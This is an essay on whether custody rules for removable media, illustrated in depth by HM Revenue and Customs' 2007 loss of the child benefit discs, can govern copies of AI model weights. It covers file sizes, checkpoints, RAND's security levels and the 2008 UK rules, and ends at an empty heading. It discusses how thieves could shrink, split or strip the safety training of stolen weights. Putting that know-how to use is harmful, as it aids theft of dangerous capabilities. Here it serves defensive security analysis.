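# Custody of removable media as a precedent for controlling copies of AI model weights

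## Weight files and the copies that exist of them

Removable media are discs, memory sticks, portable drives and tapes, which people can carry away from the machine that wrote them. Organisations that keep sensitive data on such media usually have custody rules that set out who may make a copy, how to encrypt and transport it, and who is responsible for it until it is destroyed. In a well-documented failure of such rules, HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, lost two discs holding the records of 25 million people in 2007.

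Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have a similar problem with model weights, a newer kind of file. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. The developer needs many copies to do business. Whether rules written for discs and laptops can govern those copies depends heavily on how large the files are and where they are stored.

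### What possession of the weights gives

A language model is a very long calculation. A computer converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the model's own numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict the next piece of text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts each one repeatedly until the predictions improve. The developer then saves the weights to disk. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, calls weights "massive matrices", or large grids of numbers.

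The American research organisation RAND (2024), in its report on securing model weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of which numbers to multiply in which order) and the computing power to run the model. A competent engineer might infer the architecture from the way the weights are laid out, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

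Running a large model from its weight file takes a powerful computer. vLLM's guide *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, which covers a Chinese model with 2.4 trillion parameters, lists 24 Nvidia B300 chips for the full-precision version and eight, the number in a single server, for a compressed one. An opportunist who steals a bag with a drive in it will not have that hardware at home, but a company or an intelligence service will have access to it, as will anyone able to rent the server. For them, a weight file is what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls "immediate, deployable capability". The paper contrasts this with a stolen training method, which is useless without the chips, data and staff to carry it out.

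Customers normally use a model with secret weights through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A thief running a private copy avoids these controls and, as Thiergart points out, can also remove the model's safety training.

A developer cannot get back a stolen copy of its weights. The thief duplicates the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. After most breaches a company can change passwords or reissue bank cards, but it cannot change weights on someone else's disk, and training a better model leaves the stolen one working as well as before. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing the cases of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model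 in early 2024.

In this respect weights resemble the records on the lost British discs, since nobody can reissue a date of birth either. Unlike personal records, which hardly go out of date, weights become outdated as newer models overtake them. But a model that can help with something dangerous keeps that ability when it is no longer the best.

All of this concerns weights that a developer means to keep secret, since guarding any particular copy is pointless once a company publishes the weights. Published models are still useful here because anyone can look up how big they are.

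### How large the files are

The size of a weight file follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The developer chooses how many bits to use for each weight. Using fewer bits rounds each number more coarsely, a form of compression called quantisation. One trillion parameters is a realistic size for an example, since *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a release of that size in October 2026. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a trillion parameters take up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits they take up 1 TB, and at 4 bits they take up half a terabyte.

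Published files support this, with a complication at the low end. *GLM-5.1* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that SemiAnalysis lists as a 16-bit release. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of a 4-bit model from Moonshot AI, also a Chinese company. The Qwen3.8 rows below give the sizes from the vLLM guide, converted to terabytes.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Size by the formula | Published size |
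|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 16 | 1.51 TB | 1.51 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 16 | 4.8 TB | 4.9 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 8 | 2.4 TB | 2.5 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4 | 1.2 TB | 1.5 to 1.6 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |

At 16 and 8 bits the formula is right to within a few per cent. At 4 bits the actual files are roughly 10 to 30 per cent larger than it predicts, because such formats carry some overhead. Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4, according to Moonshot AI's technical description of the model, *Kimi K3*. MXFP4 stores an extra 8-bit scaling number for each block of 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 TB for the whole model. The rest of the excess probably comes from parts of the model that the developer left at higher precision.

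Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, offers a version of Qwen3.8 that takes up 397 gigabytes (GB, a billion bytes). This version uses about 1.3 bits per weight and is a twelfth of the 16-bit size, but it loses some accuracy. *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*, posted by an individual under the name dudeman2512, describes making an 8-bit copy by streaming the model through piece by piece, so the whole model never had to fit in memory. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits per weight, so its 1.56 TB release is the model at full quality.

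The size on the developer's disk therefore overstates how much data a thief has to carry. RAND advises developers to assume that attackers will copy only 4 bits of each weight. It adds that in models built from many specialised sub-networks, as most large ones now are, perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. Its rule of thumb is to treat the effective size as at most a tenth of the size in memory. For the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, that is 200 GB or less, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

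Developers of secret models do not publish file sizes. RAND could say only that GPT-4 was probably terabytes in size, and the leading secret models of 2026 may well be larger than any model in the table.

"Weight file" is also a simplification, because a model's weights can be split across many files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is listed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as 96 numbered parts of about 17 GB each. One part fits on a cheap memory stick and will not run by itself, but a thief could take the parts on different days.

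### Why a training checkpoint is larger

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's state saved during training. Training runs last for weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which will fail, and a checkpoint lets engineers restart from the last save. They need more than the weights to resume properly.

Under Adam, the standard training method, the computer keeps two running averages for every weight. One tracks the direction in which recent examples have pushed the weight, and the other tracks the size of those pushes. Each average typically takes 4 bytes. The computer also keeps a 4-byte master copy of the weight, because many of the changes are too small to register in a 16-bit number. A checkpoint therefore takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 14 if it includes the 2-byte working copy. For a trillion parameters, that is 12 to 14 TB, six or seven times the size of the finished 16-bit file.

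The multiple depends on the training method. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, notes that Moonshot AI trained an earlier model with a newer method, Muon, which keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. The same calculation then gives 8 to 10 bytes per parameter. Some developers also store the averages at lower precision.

A checkpoint's extra size protects very little. Someone who obtains one can discard the optimizer's running averages and round the weights to lower precision, which shrinks the file to half a terabyte. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it may predate the safety training.

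### The copies a developer holds

A company with one secret model has a whole population of files that contain it. The sizes below are for a trillion parameters.

| Copy | What it is for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Restarting a run after a failure, or going back to an earlier stage | Up to 14 TB each |
| Inference servers | Answering users' requests | 0.5 to 2 TB for each group of chips |
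| Partner clouds | Serving the model from another company's data centres | 0.5 to 2 TB for each group of chips |
| Backups | Recovering from fire, deletion or sabotage | 2 TB, more for checkpoints |
| Transfer drives | Carrying weights to a site where the network is too slow or absent | Whatever the site needs |
| Staff machines | Experiments and debugging | Often a compressed version |
| Compressed versions | Running the model on fewer chips | 0.5 to 1 TB |
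| Fine-tuned versions | Adapting the model to a task or customer by further training | 2 TB, or a few GB for an add-on file |

Inference servers probably hold most of the copies. Each group of chips that answers requests independently has to hold the complete weights in memory. If a developer served the compressed Qwen3.8 in separate groups of eight chips, a fleet of 10,000 chips would hold 1,250 copies. Servers load and delete these copies as demand changes, so it is awkward to treat them like numbered discs in a safe.

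Fine-tuned versions vary more than the others because a developer may save a full new set of weights or only a small add-on file that records the changes. The add-on is useless without the original model, but a full fine-tuned set is as valuable to a thief as the original, and sometimes more so. A search of the company's network for exact duplicates will miss both compressed and fine-tuned versions because their bytes differ from those of the parent file.

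Copies of weights on staff machines most closely resemble the old problem of controlling laptops and memory sticks. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common as storage moved to data centres.

Developers may also keep copies of the weights unintentionally. RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training and duplicates that a researcher made for brief use and forgot. The security team may not know that these copies exist, and if one is poorly protected, a thief can take it and avoid every defence around the main copy. RAND's examples of this weakness come from outside AI and include a government employee's stolen laptop and a memory stick that an airport worker dropped in the street.

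### Plaintext, encryption, keys and custody

Plaintext is data that anyone who obtains it can read or use. The term isn't limited to text, so a weight file that a computer can load directly is plaintext. Encryption scrambles data so that it is useless without a secret number, the key, which turns it back into plaintext. The encrypted file is about as large as the original, but the key is tiny. RAND's guidance recommends keys of at least 128 bits at its lowest level of protection and at least 256 bits (32 bytes) at every higher level.

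When a 2 TB weight file is encrypted, its custodian only has to guard the 32-byte key while the copy is in storage or transit. Encryption does less to protect a copy in use, because an ordinary server has to hold the weights in memory as plaintext to calculate with them.

Custody means recorded responsibility for a particular copy, from its creation to its destruction. The record shows who made the copy, where it is and who is responsible for it now. Custody is independent of encryption, since a company can lose track of an encrypted drive and can know exactly where an unencrypted copy is kept.

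### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker each level would probably stop, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the team sizes and budgets behind the grades. SL1 is for amateurs, such as one person with a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop a capable professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000, or a skilled group that is not trying very hard. SL3 covers criminal syndicates, comparable to ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, and insiders, who have far fewer resources but start with access. SL4 is meant for the routine operations of leading state agencies, comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. SL5 is for the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with something like 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. Each level includes the measures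 of those below it. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach, and a year later Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The scale measures resistance to theft, so it is an imperfect fit for a loss like that of 2007, because a disc can go missing in the post without any attacker and RAND includes insiders only from SL3.

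## How HM Revenue and Customs lost the child benefit discs

An official at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) put the child benefit discs in the internal post on 18 October 2007, and they never arrived. There is no evidence that anyone stole them. The government appointed Kieran Poynter, chairman of the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, to investigate the loss. In *Review of information security at HM Revenue and Customs*, Poynter (2008) reconstructed the events from emails, interviews and an examination of the computers involved. More than thirty HMRC officials had played some part.

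At the time, nearly every British family with children received child benefit, a state payment. *Loss of UK child benefit data*, by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says the discs held names, addresses, children's dates of birth, parents' National Insurance numbers and bank details. The Open Rights Group's *Discgate* breaks the 25 million people down into 7.25 million claimants, 15.5 million children and 2.25 million partners or other carers, plus 12,500 agents and 3,000 people who claimed under court instructions. The compressed data fitted on two 700-megabyte CDs, whereas the 1.56 TB release of Kimi K3 would need more than 2,200.

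HMRC had a legitimate reason to put the whole database on discs. Every six months, Electronic Data Systems (EDS), the contractor that ran the child benefit mainframe, copied the records onto two CDs for HMRC's fraud unit in Washington, in north-east England. The unit loaded the records onto a computer with no network connection, in a locked and alarmed room, and drew samples of claims to check.

### The March transfer

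The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government accounts for Parliament, audited child benefit separately for the first time in 2006–07. An HMRC appraisal suggested that wrong payments might come to as much as £100 million, above the auditors' £75 million threshold for a significant error. On 23 February 2007 the auditors decided to draw their own random sample of cases, but they did not formally tell HMRC about the change.

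On 1 March the lead auditor telephoned HMRC's liaison officer for the audit and asked for details of all the cases that had opened or closed during the year, which numbered at least 600,000. The liaison officer found that the fraud unit had recently received a copy of the entire database. Reusing that copy would cost nothing, while a colleague had told her that a new extract from EDS would cost £15,000. Another official later told Poynter that £5,000 was a more accurate figure.

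An IT manager objected. He suggested that the auditors take a sample, and he wanted written assurance about how they would look after and dispose of the discs. "Things do get mislaid and imagine the uproar", he wrote to colleagues on 12 March. The liaison officer had wrongly told him that the NAO was entitled to see anything. Under HMRC's own guidance, the auditors had a right to documents they reasonably required, and staff were supposed to ask why the auditors wanted them.

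HMRC sent the auditor twelve sample records to show him the format. On 13 March he replied that he did not need addresses, bank details or parents' details, and asked whether HMRC could remove them to make the file smaller. The liaison officer answered the same afternoon that HMRC had to use data it already held and avoid extra scans that might cost money. The auditor told Poynter that he took this to mean he would get everything or nothing. The liaison officer had meant him to raise the question the next day, at a meeting with HMRC statisticians who could have cut the data down. He thought the meeting was about something else, and nobody put the extract on the agenda.

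HMRC probably did not need to spend the money. The computer in the locked room already had a sampling program, IDEA, that could have produced the smaller file at virtually no cost, but nobody considered using it. Dave Hartnett, HMRC's acting chairman after the loss, told MPs that HMRC had produced a cut-down version at the same site for the banks' payments body, to the best of his knowledge without significant cost (Committee of Public Accounts, *Loss of Data by HM Revenue & Customs*, 2007).

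The auditor's computer was too slow for the full database, so in mid-March he took the two discs away. Witnesses disagree about who handed them over and who agreed to it. He kept them at home over a weekend and passed them to KPMG, an accountancy firm that was helping with the audit. They then went into a safe at the NAO's London office, and he brought them back by hand on 16 April.

This was a rough form of custody, in which a junior IT officer had told a colleague in writing that she was responsible for the discs until they came back. But no senior manager had approved the transfer, and because the discs came back safely, none heard about it. By the autumn, staff on both sides had a precedent for handing over the full database.

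### Four sets of discs in October

In September the fraud unit's manager told the auditor that the next scan was due and referred him to the same junior IT officer. The auditor telephoned the officer on 2 October and asked for a full copy. The officer questioned whether the auditor needed all of it. The auditor cited continuity with March and confirmed the request by email, asking for delivery "as safely as possible due to their content". He told Poynter that after the refusal in March he felt he had no choice but to ask for everything. Nobody copied in HMRC's new liaison officer for the audit.

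On 4 October, EDS burned the scan onto two CDs, which Poynter calls Set A. The IT officer collected them in person and delivered them to the fraud unit, which loaded the data and locked the discs away.

The NAO was supposed to get a copy of Set A. The IT officer forwarded the request to a member of the fraud unit, who was uneasy and did not think it was his job. He did nothing, and on 12 October he went on holiday. On 18 October the IT officer asked someone else in the unit, who tried to burn two new discs, failed, and handed over the originals instead.

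The IT officer put Set A in a padded envelope addressed to the NAO in London, sealed that inside a yellow internal-post envelope and left it in the out tray for Tax Post, which he believed was a secure courier. The delivery company TNT ran Tax Post for HMRC and kept no record of individual items. TNT also ran a tracked service from the same address, but the officer did not know about it.

On 22 October the auditor searched his own post room. The next day he telephoned the liaison officer, who found him angry. Until that call, the liaison officer had not known that anyone had posted discs. On 24 October the IT officer arranged a replacement. The fraud unit made Set B as a backup and Set C for the auditors. The IT officer checked Set C before sending it, found that it had no password and returned it. The unit then made Set D, with a password. This time the IT officer took the package to the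 post room himself and sent it by tracked courier. It arrived the following day.

| Set | Who made it | Date | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | EDS, from the mainframe | 4 October | Posted untracked on 18 October and lost |
| B | Fraud unit, as a backup | 24 October | Stayed in the locked room |
| C | Fraud unit, for the auditors | 24 October | Returned because it had no password, then kept in the locked room |
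| D | Fraud unit, for the auditors | 24 October | Sent by tracked courier, reached the NAO on 25 October |

The replacement was handled much better than the original, with a password check and a record of delivery, but it still contained everybody's records. HMRC made three more full copies of the database in response to losing one. The auditors were short of time, and nobody reconsidered whether they needed all the data.

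### Three weeks before anyone reported the loss

On the evening of 24 October the auditor wrote that the two organisations needed "a better way" to move the data. Two days later a member of the fraud unit expressed "grave concerns" and proposed handing discs over in person in future. Neither message was a formal report of a security incident.

The IT officer kept asking whether Set A had turned up. On 31 October the auditor said he was moving offices and some of his post was taking two or three weeks to arrive. The IT unit decided to wait another five working days. The officer filed an incident report on 8 November, 21 days after posting the discs. Poynter thought an immediate search might have had a better chance of finding them.

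Sending the discs by Tax Post made this delay easier, because it was always possible that the envelope was just slow. A tracked parcel would have had an expected delivery date and a record of its last known location.

According to the Open Rights Group's timeline, Alistair Darling, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, learned of the loss on 10 November. HMRC told the Metropolitan Police on 15 November. Statewatch's *Computer records of the personal data of 25 million people goes missing* quotes Darling's statement to the House of Commons on 20 November that records for 25 million individuals and 7.25 million families were missing. Out-Law News' *HMRC loses records on 25 million people in the post* (2007) reported that he blamed junior staff for breaching procedures. HMRC's chairman, Paul Gray, resigned.

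### How the discs were protected

HMRC instructed EDS on the order form to compress the files and protect them with a password. EDS used WinZip 8.1, a common compression program, and gave all 100 files the same password of seven letters and numbers. Anyone who worked out the password for one file could open the other 99. Poynter described the encryption as low-grade and unsuitable for this much sensitive data on a portable disc.

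The handling of the password was better than the password itself. EDS emailed it to the IT officer separately from the discs, and the auditors were to receive it only after confirming that the discs had arrived, so the lost envelope probably did not contain it. Set D had a different password, so sending that one to the auditor did not expose Set A.

The evidence best supports describing the discs as weakly encrypted, though they are often called "unencrypted". Darling told Parliament that the data was not encrypted. At the committee hearing, the MP Philip Dunne, who had consulted a software expert, pointed out that a WinZip 8 password does encrypt the contents. Hartnett replied that any such encryption was "utterly insufficient" for data of this kind. Poynter refers to "low grade encryption" in one part of his report and to "unencrypted" discs in another.

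### Rules that staff broke and rules that did not exist

Poynter identified two serious breaches of HMRC policy, one of which was the lack of authorisation. The security manual prohibited taking information off-site without appropriate authority. Under separate guidance on the NAO, staff were to get a clear explanation of each request and clear it with a senior manager. Neither the March nor the October transfer had this clearance.

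The guidance was vague, though, about how senior the manager had to be, which unit they should come from and what form the approval should take. Poynter considered whether the September email from the fraud unit manager, who outranked the IT officer, might count as approval. He thought this would be hard to argue, because the email didn't mention handing over the full scan or taking it off-site.

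The other breach was the use of Tax Post. The manual required reliable transport, authorised couriers and "a full audit trail throughout" for data moved on physical media. This rule was clear enough, and HMRC already had a tracked service that would have met it.

No rule required staff to encrypt the discs. HMRC insisted on encryption only for information with a security marking above "restricted". The manual required staff to consider whether a large collection of records needed a higher marking than the records it contained, but gave them little help deciding. The rules on removable media mostly told each unit to write its own procedures, and many units had not done so.

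HMRC knew about the gap because it had lost data before. Its IT unit had drafted a strategy that would have required encryption on all removable media. The draft, version 0.2, was dated 15 October 2007, three days before Set A went into the out tray.

HMRC also largely failed to control copies made from data it had already extracted from the mainframe. When the fraud unit wanted a scan from the mainframe, staff had to fill in a form that specified the contents, the password protection and a secure courier, and two senior managers reportedly had to sign it. Copying the same data for the auditors involved no form or signature. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with weights, because it makes most of its copies from other copies.

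### What the two inquiries blamed

Poynter thought a significant cause of the loss was the lack of a data owner, a named person whose permission staff would need before releasing the data. Child benefit had a "data guardian" in 2004, but the post had lapsed, and at the time of the loss three units disagreed about who owned the scan. Elsewhere in his report, Poynter writes that HMRC had recently introduced data guardians and that staff did not yet understand the role. Either way, nobody was acting as guardian of these discs. He thought that if there had been a guardian, the discs would have been highly unlikely to leave the building in March without that person's authority, and that a properly trained guardian would not have allowed staff to use the internal post in October.

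This is plausible, but events in March give some reason for doubt. The senior official in charge of child benefit was the nearest thing HMRC had to a data owner. The liaison officer emailed him on 5 March to ask whether he was content for the full scan to be used, and copied him into her reply to the auditor on 13 March. He did not act on either email because he thought colleagues were about to cut the data down. By his account he approved the release of only twelve sample records, and Poynter found no reason to disbelieve him. Having someone in charge is not enough if staff can go ahead without an answer, so a data owner would have needed the power to hold up the transfer until he or she explicitly agreed to it.

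Poynter also blamed confusion over the contact points. HMRC and the NAO had agreed to send requests through named liaison officers, but the arrangement was informal and few people knew of it. In October the auditor dealt directly with the IT officer, as the fraud unit's manager had suggested, and the liaison officer dropped out of the correspondence. Including him might not have helped, because he described his role as putting people in touch with each other, and nobody had given him authority to refuse a request.

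Most of the staff Poynter's team interviewed had never heard of the security manual. It was hundreds of pages long and kept on an internal website with a poor search function. Those involved had received little or no security training since joining. Poynter found no evidence that anyone had knowingly disregarded a rule.

He traced these failings to the top of the organisation, where information security "simply wasn't a management priority". Responsibility for the child benefit data was split between five parts of HMRC, each reporting to a different director general. He looked for a link with job cuts but found none.

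When HMRC banned unencrypted bulk transfers after the loss, it discovered several that senior managers had not known about. At least three were regular downloads of the entire child benefit database, which staff put on unencrypted media and sent through the internal mail. These transfers are the best evidence that the fault lay with the institution, because they show that the October posting was much closer to normal practice than Darling's first statement suggested.

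A separate inquiry by the Independent Police Complaints Commission (2008), which then also handled serious complaints against HMRC, examined whether any official had committed a crime or a disciplinary offence. It concluded that individual staff were not to blame. It found a "muddle through" ethos and no visible management of data security at any level, and it considered such a loss inevitable. The lawyer Bridget Treacy, who compared the two reports in Privacy & Data Protection (2008), notes that the Commission found no evidence of criminality in the release of the data.

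The inquiries agree on most points, with one main difference. The Commission found a complete lack of meaningful systems, while Poynter found that HMRC had detailed policies that would probably have prevented the loss if staff had followed them. Poynter's account fits the facts better, at least on transport, where both the rule and the tracked service existed. But whether the policies existed made little practical difference to an official who had never seen the manual.

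The Commission put more weight on urgency. It believed staff chose how to send the discs according to how soon the auditors needed them. It also criticised the slow response to the loss and recommended that HMRC report breaches promptly in future. Grice (2008) observed in *Ministers wrong to blame staff* that the two reports undermined the government's attempt to blame junior officials for the loss.

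### What followed, and what became of the discs

The Information Commissioner served an enforcement notice on HMRC on 14 July 2008. According to PL&B's *UK E-news, Issue 76*, he found that HMRC had breached data protection law in two ways, by failing to keep the data secure and by putting more personal data on the discs than their purpose required. The second would have been a breach even if the discs had arrived. The notice gave HMRC 36 months to carry out whichever of Poynter's 45 recommendations were still outstanding, and required it to publish a progress report each year. Failure to comply with such a notice was a criminal offence (Out-Law News, 2008).

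HMRC had already disabled the copying of data to removable media across its network, and restored it only for critical work with the approval of two directors. It had also appointed data guardians for every area and required senior approval for bulk transfers. New government-wide rules followed, and the regulator gained the power to impose fines.

All this cost far more than a new extract would have. ITPro's *Two reports slam HMRC for data breach* reported planned spending of £155 million on data security at HMRC. Poynter's inquiry alone cost £3.6 million, 240 times the higher estimate for the extract that the liaison officer had not wanted to pay for.

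Nobody has ever reported finding Set A. HMRC, TNT and the police all searched for it, and the head of the NAO told MPs that officers had looked in every desk and cupboard in his building. According to a BBC report stored by News Sniffer, the police were believed to think someone had thrown the discs out as rubbish, and officers had visited several tips around London. By mid-January 2008 the police were winding the search down.

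There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the data. In December 2007 Hartnett told MPs there was no sign that the discs had fallen into the wrong hands. The banks had advised HMRC that the records alone would not give access to anyone's account, but Hartnett accepted that a criminal might combine them with other information. The enforcement notice seven months later recorded no proof of damage, though it called the likelihood of distress self-evident. Frank Abagnale, a former con man turned fraud expert, said he believed someone had paid for the theft of the discs, but Poynter found no evidence of malice.

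The lack of known misuse is only moderately reassuring. People whose details are used in a fraud seldom find out where the fraudster got them, so limited misuse of the discs could have gone unnoticed. If the discs ended up in a rubbish tip, luck protected the 25 million people whose details they held at least as much as the password did.

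## Rules for laptops, memory sticks and discs, and what they achieved

On 21 November 2007, the day after Darling told Parliament about the lost discs, the Prime Minister asked Sir Gus O'Donnell, Britain's most senior civil servant, to check how government departments stored and used data. O'Donnell's final report, the Cabinet Office's *Data Handling Procedures in Government*, came out in June 2008, the same month as Poynter's. A shorter document, the UK government's *Cross Government Actions*, contains the binding rules, which covered central departments and any contractor that handled personal data for them.

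### What the 2008 rules required

The rules allowed portable copies only as a last resort. Ideally, staff would work with personal data on computers in secure premises. If they had to work elsewhere, they were to view the data over a secure connection that left no permanent copy on their own machine. The next choice was a protected transfer to a computer on another secure site. If none of these was possible, departments could use removable media, which here included laptops, but they had to record their reasons.

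A copy on removable media could then contain only the data that the job needed, which meant limiting both the number of people covered and the amount of detail about each. It needed a password or similar check as well as encryption to FIPS 140-2, an American standard for testing encryption products. Managers were to let staff write to removable media only where the work absolutely required it, and to monitor those who could. Whoever was responsible for the disc or stick had to treat it like "a large amount of their own cash".

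Each department also had to name an "information asset owner" for every collection of information. The owner was a senior person involved in running the relevant business. They had to know what the collection contained, who could see it and how it moved, and had to give written approval for decisions about removable media.

HMRC's lost discs would have failed the tests on minimum data, encryption and approval. Because approval had to be written, staff could also no longer go ahead on an unanswered email. But the wording seems to have let an owner approve a practice for a whole area of business without looking at each copy. An owner who approved a six-monthly scan once could have let staff keep making it for years.

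The rules relied on annual checks to catch this. Departments had to check whether a sample of the people who could write to removable media still needed that access, and inspect a sample of the media. They also had to send some erased media to testers, who would try to recover the data.

Full backup tapes were an exception, and departments could leave them unencrypted if they thought encryption would make recovery from a disaster too slow or uncertain. Because these tapes contain everything, departments had to guard them like very large sums of public cash, record them, and check the tapes against the record. The rules did not require a similar register for ordinary encrypted memory sticks. Somebody was responsible for each stick, but custody was incomplete because inspectors had no list to check whether every stick still existed.

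Before any bulk transfer, HMRC staff now had to ask whether they needed to send the data, get senior approval if they did, and then choose a suitably secure method. HMRC also banned unencrypted laptops outside secure premises and distributed 111,000 copies of a pocket rulebook.

Poynter wanted HMRC to go further and phase out physical transfers of digital data, except for backup tapes. He believed the vast majority of losses happened during such transfers, and he doubted tighter controls could hold for long while HMRC needed so many transfers. It ran about 650 systems from some 900 sites, and staff often moved data on physical media to keep the systems consistent. He recommended a single record for each taxpayer, which would remove the reason for many of the copies. An AI developer could do something similar by letting researchers run experiments on a central copy of the weights, so fewer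 of them would have a reason to request their own.

### Why a large collection needs more protection

Under the 2008 rules, a single record needed protection if it linked an identifiable person to information that could cause them harm or distress, such as bank details or health records. They also required protection for any non-public source of information about 1,000 or more identifiable people, even if the information was unlikely to harm them. A list of 1,000 names and telephone numbers therefore needed encryption on a memory stick, while a list of 50 might not.

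Under the aggregation rule, a large collection is more sensitive than any single record in it. A disc with 25 million records is as easy to steal as a disc with one, and it is more worth stealing. It also lets the thief search for particular people and match them against other sources. The rules therefore allowed departments to give large collections a higher security marking. Any department whose work involved data on 100,000 or more people also had to hire independent experts to try to break into its systems.

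A fixed number is cruder than relying on judgement, as HMRC's old manual did, but a junior official with a deadline can apply it without knowing anything about security. Any threshold is arbitrary, however, and the rules describe 1,000 as a minimum that departments should lower where the people or the information are unusually sensitive.

Weights are an extreme case of aggregation, because a few thousand of a model's numbers are useless to a thief but the complete file gives the thief the whole model. A size threshold is therefore harder to set for weights than for personal records, where half the file is worth roughly half as much. A thief who took one of Kimi K3's 96 parts each week would have the whole model in under two years without making a large transfer. The 2008 rules did not require a running total of what each person had copied, and a rule for weights would need one.

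### The same controls in American standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Its Media Protection family of controls covers largely the same subjects as the British rules.

| Control | What the organisation does | Nearest British rule of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
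| Access | Limits who may handle each type of media | The data owner keeps access to a minimum |
| Marking | Labels media with any limits on handling and distribution | Staff handle personal data as at least "Protect" |
| Storage | Keeps media physically secure until someone erases or destroys it | Data stays on secure premises where possible |
| Transport | Protects media outside secure areas, documents the journey and allows only authorised people to carry it | The responsible person treats it like cash |
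| Sanitisation | Erases media before disposal, reuse or release | Departments control disposal and test a sample |
| Use | Restricts or bans types of media on particular systems, and bans portable devices that have no identifiable owner | Few staff can write to removable media |

The American version is more demanding about transport. An organisation must keep track of who is accountable for the media in transit, and an optional extra requires a named custodian for the journey. The catalogue is deliberately general, though, and many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which media to restrict and who may use them. A company can therefore adopt all six controls and still protect its data badly if it fills in the blanks too leniently.

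Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is, and the data stays on the disc until something overwrites it. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* treats erasure as a matter of degree, defining it as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The current edition, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), replaced one from 2014 and focuses more on running an erasure programme across a whole organisation.

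Jetico, which sells erasure software, lists the guide's three methods as Clear, Purge and Destroy. Clearing usually means overwriting the data with the drive's ordinary commands, which defeats simple recovery software. Purging is supposed to prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory. Destroying, for example by shredding or melting, also leaves the drive unusable.

The right way to erase data depends on the medium. A strong magnetic field wipes a tape but not a memory stick. Overwriting a flash drive can miss data because the drive moves data around internally and keeps spare space. Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. The organisation encrypts everything it writes to the drive and later destroys the key, which takes seconds whatever the drive's size. This fails if somebody has kept a copy of the key, or if plaintext reached the drive before encryption was switched on.

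Erasing or shredding a drive, however thoroughly, does not remove copies of the weights already made from it. How useful a certificate of destruction is therefore depends on how well the existing copies have been recorded.

### The Home Office's lost memory stick

The British rules were about two months old when a contractor lost a memory stick holding details of every prisoner in England and Wales. PA Consulting, a management consultancy, worked for the Home Office on JTrack, a system that police and prosecutors used to track prolific offenders. SCL's *PA Consulting Termination* reprints Home Secretary Jacqui Smith's statement on the findings of an inquiry. The Home Office had sent the data to PA securely. A PA employee then put it on an unencrypted stick to move it between computers on the firm's own premises. The stick went missing, and extensive searches failed to find it. It was also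 unlabelled, according to The Register (2008).

The Independent reported that the stick held the names, dates of birth and expected release dates of 84,000 prisoners. It also held the addresses of 33,000 prolific offenders and further information on 10,000 "priority" offenders. The Home Office, police chiefs and the Ministry of Justice assessed the risk to the public and to the offenders as low. *The Ombudsman's assessment of the loss of personal data* reports that the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, received 449 about the loss from prisoners and former prisoners in four months. She decided not to investigate them.

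The government ended PA's contract, which ITPro's *Government contractor axed over lost prisoner details* valued at £1.5 million, and took the work in-house. Out-Law's *Home Office vows to better protect personal data* reported that the Information Commissioner found the Home Office in breach of data protection law even though it had used a contractor. The department had to promise that it and its contractors would encrypt every portable device that carried personal data.

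Encryption protected the data in transit between the two organisations. The data was lost at the next step, from a copy the recipient had made for its own convenience. As at HMRC, the controls were weaker at this second step, though in PA's case a rule already prohibited what the employee did, and Smith said the contract's terms on data handling were "robust". Evidently nothing on PA's computers prevented the copying. HMRC's block on writing to removable media protects data much better than a contract clause, because it works even if employees have never read the contract.

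One loss so soon after the rules came in is weak evidence of how well they worked later, but it does show how a rule can weaken as it passes down a chain of suppliers. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wrote to its own suppliers, extending the encryption requirement to their employees and subcontractors. But it asked for encryption "ideally" to the standard that the government's rules had set as a minimum, and left suppliers to find suitable software. A developer that sends weights to a partner's data centre takes a similar risk, because the partner's staff may be able to copy whatever the partner's machines decrypt.

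### What the government measured

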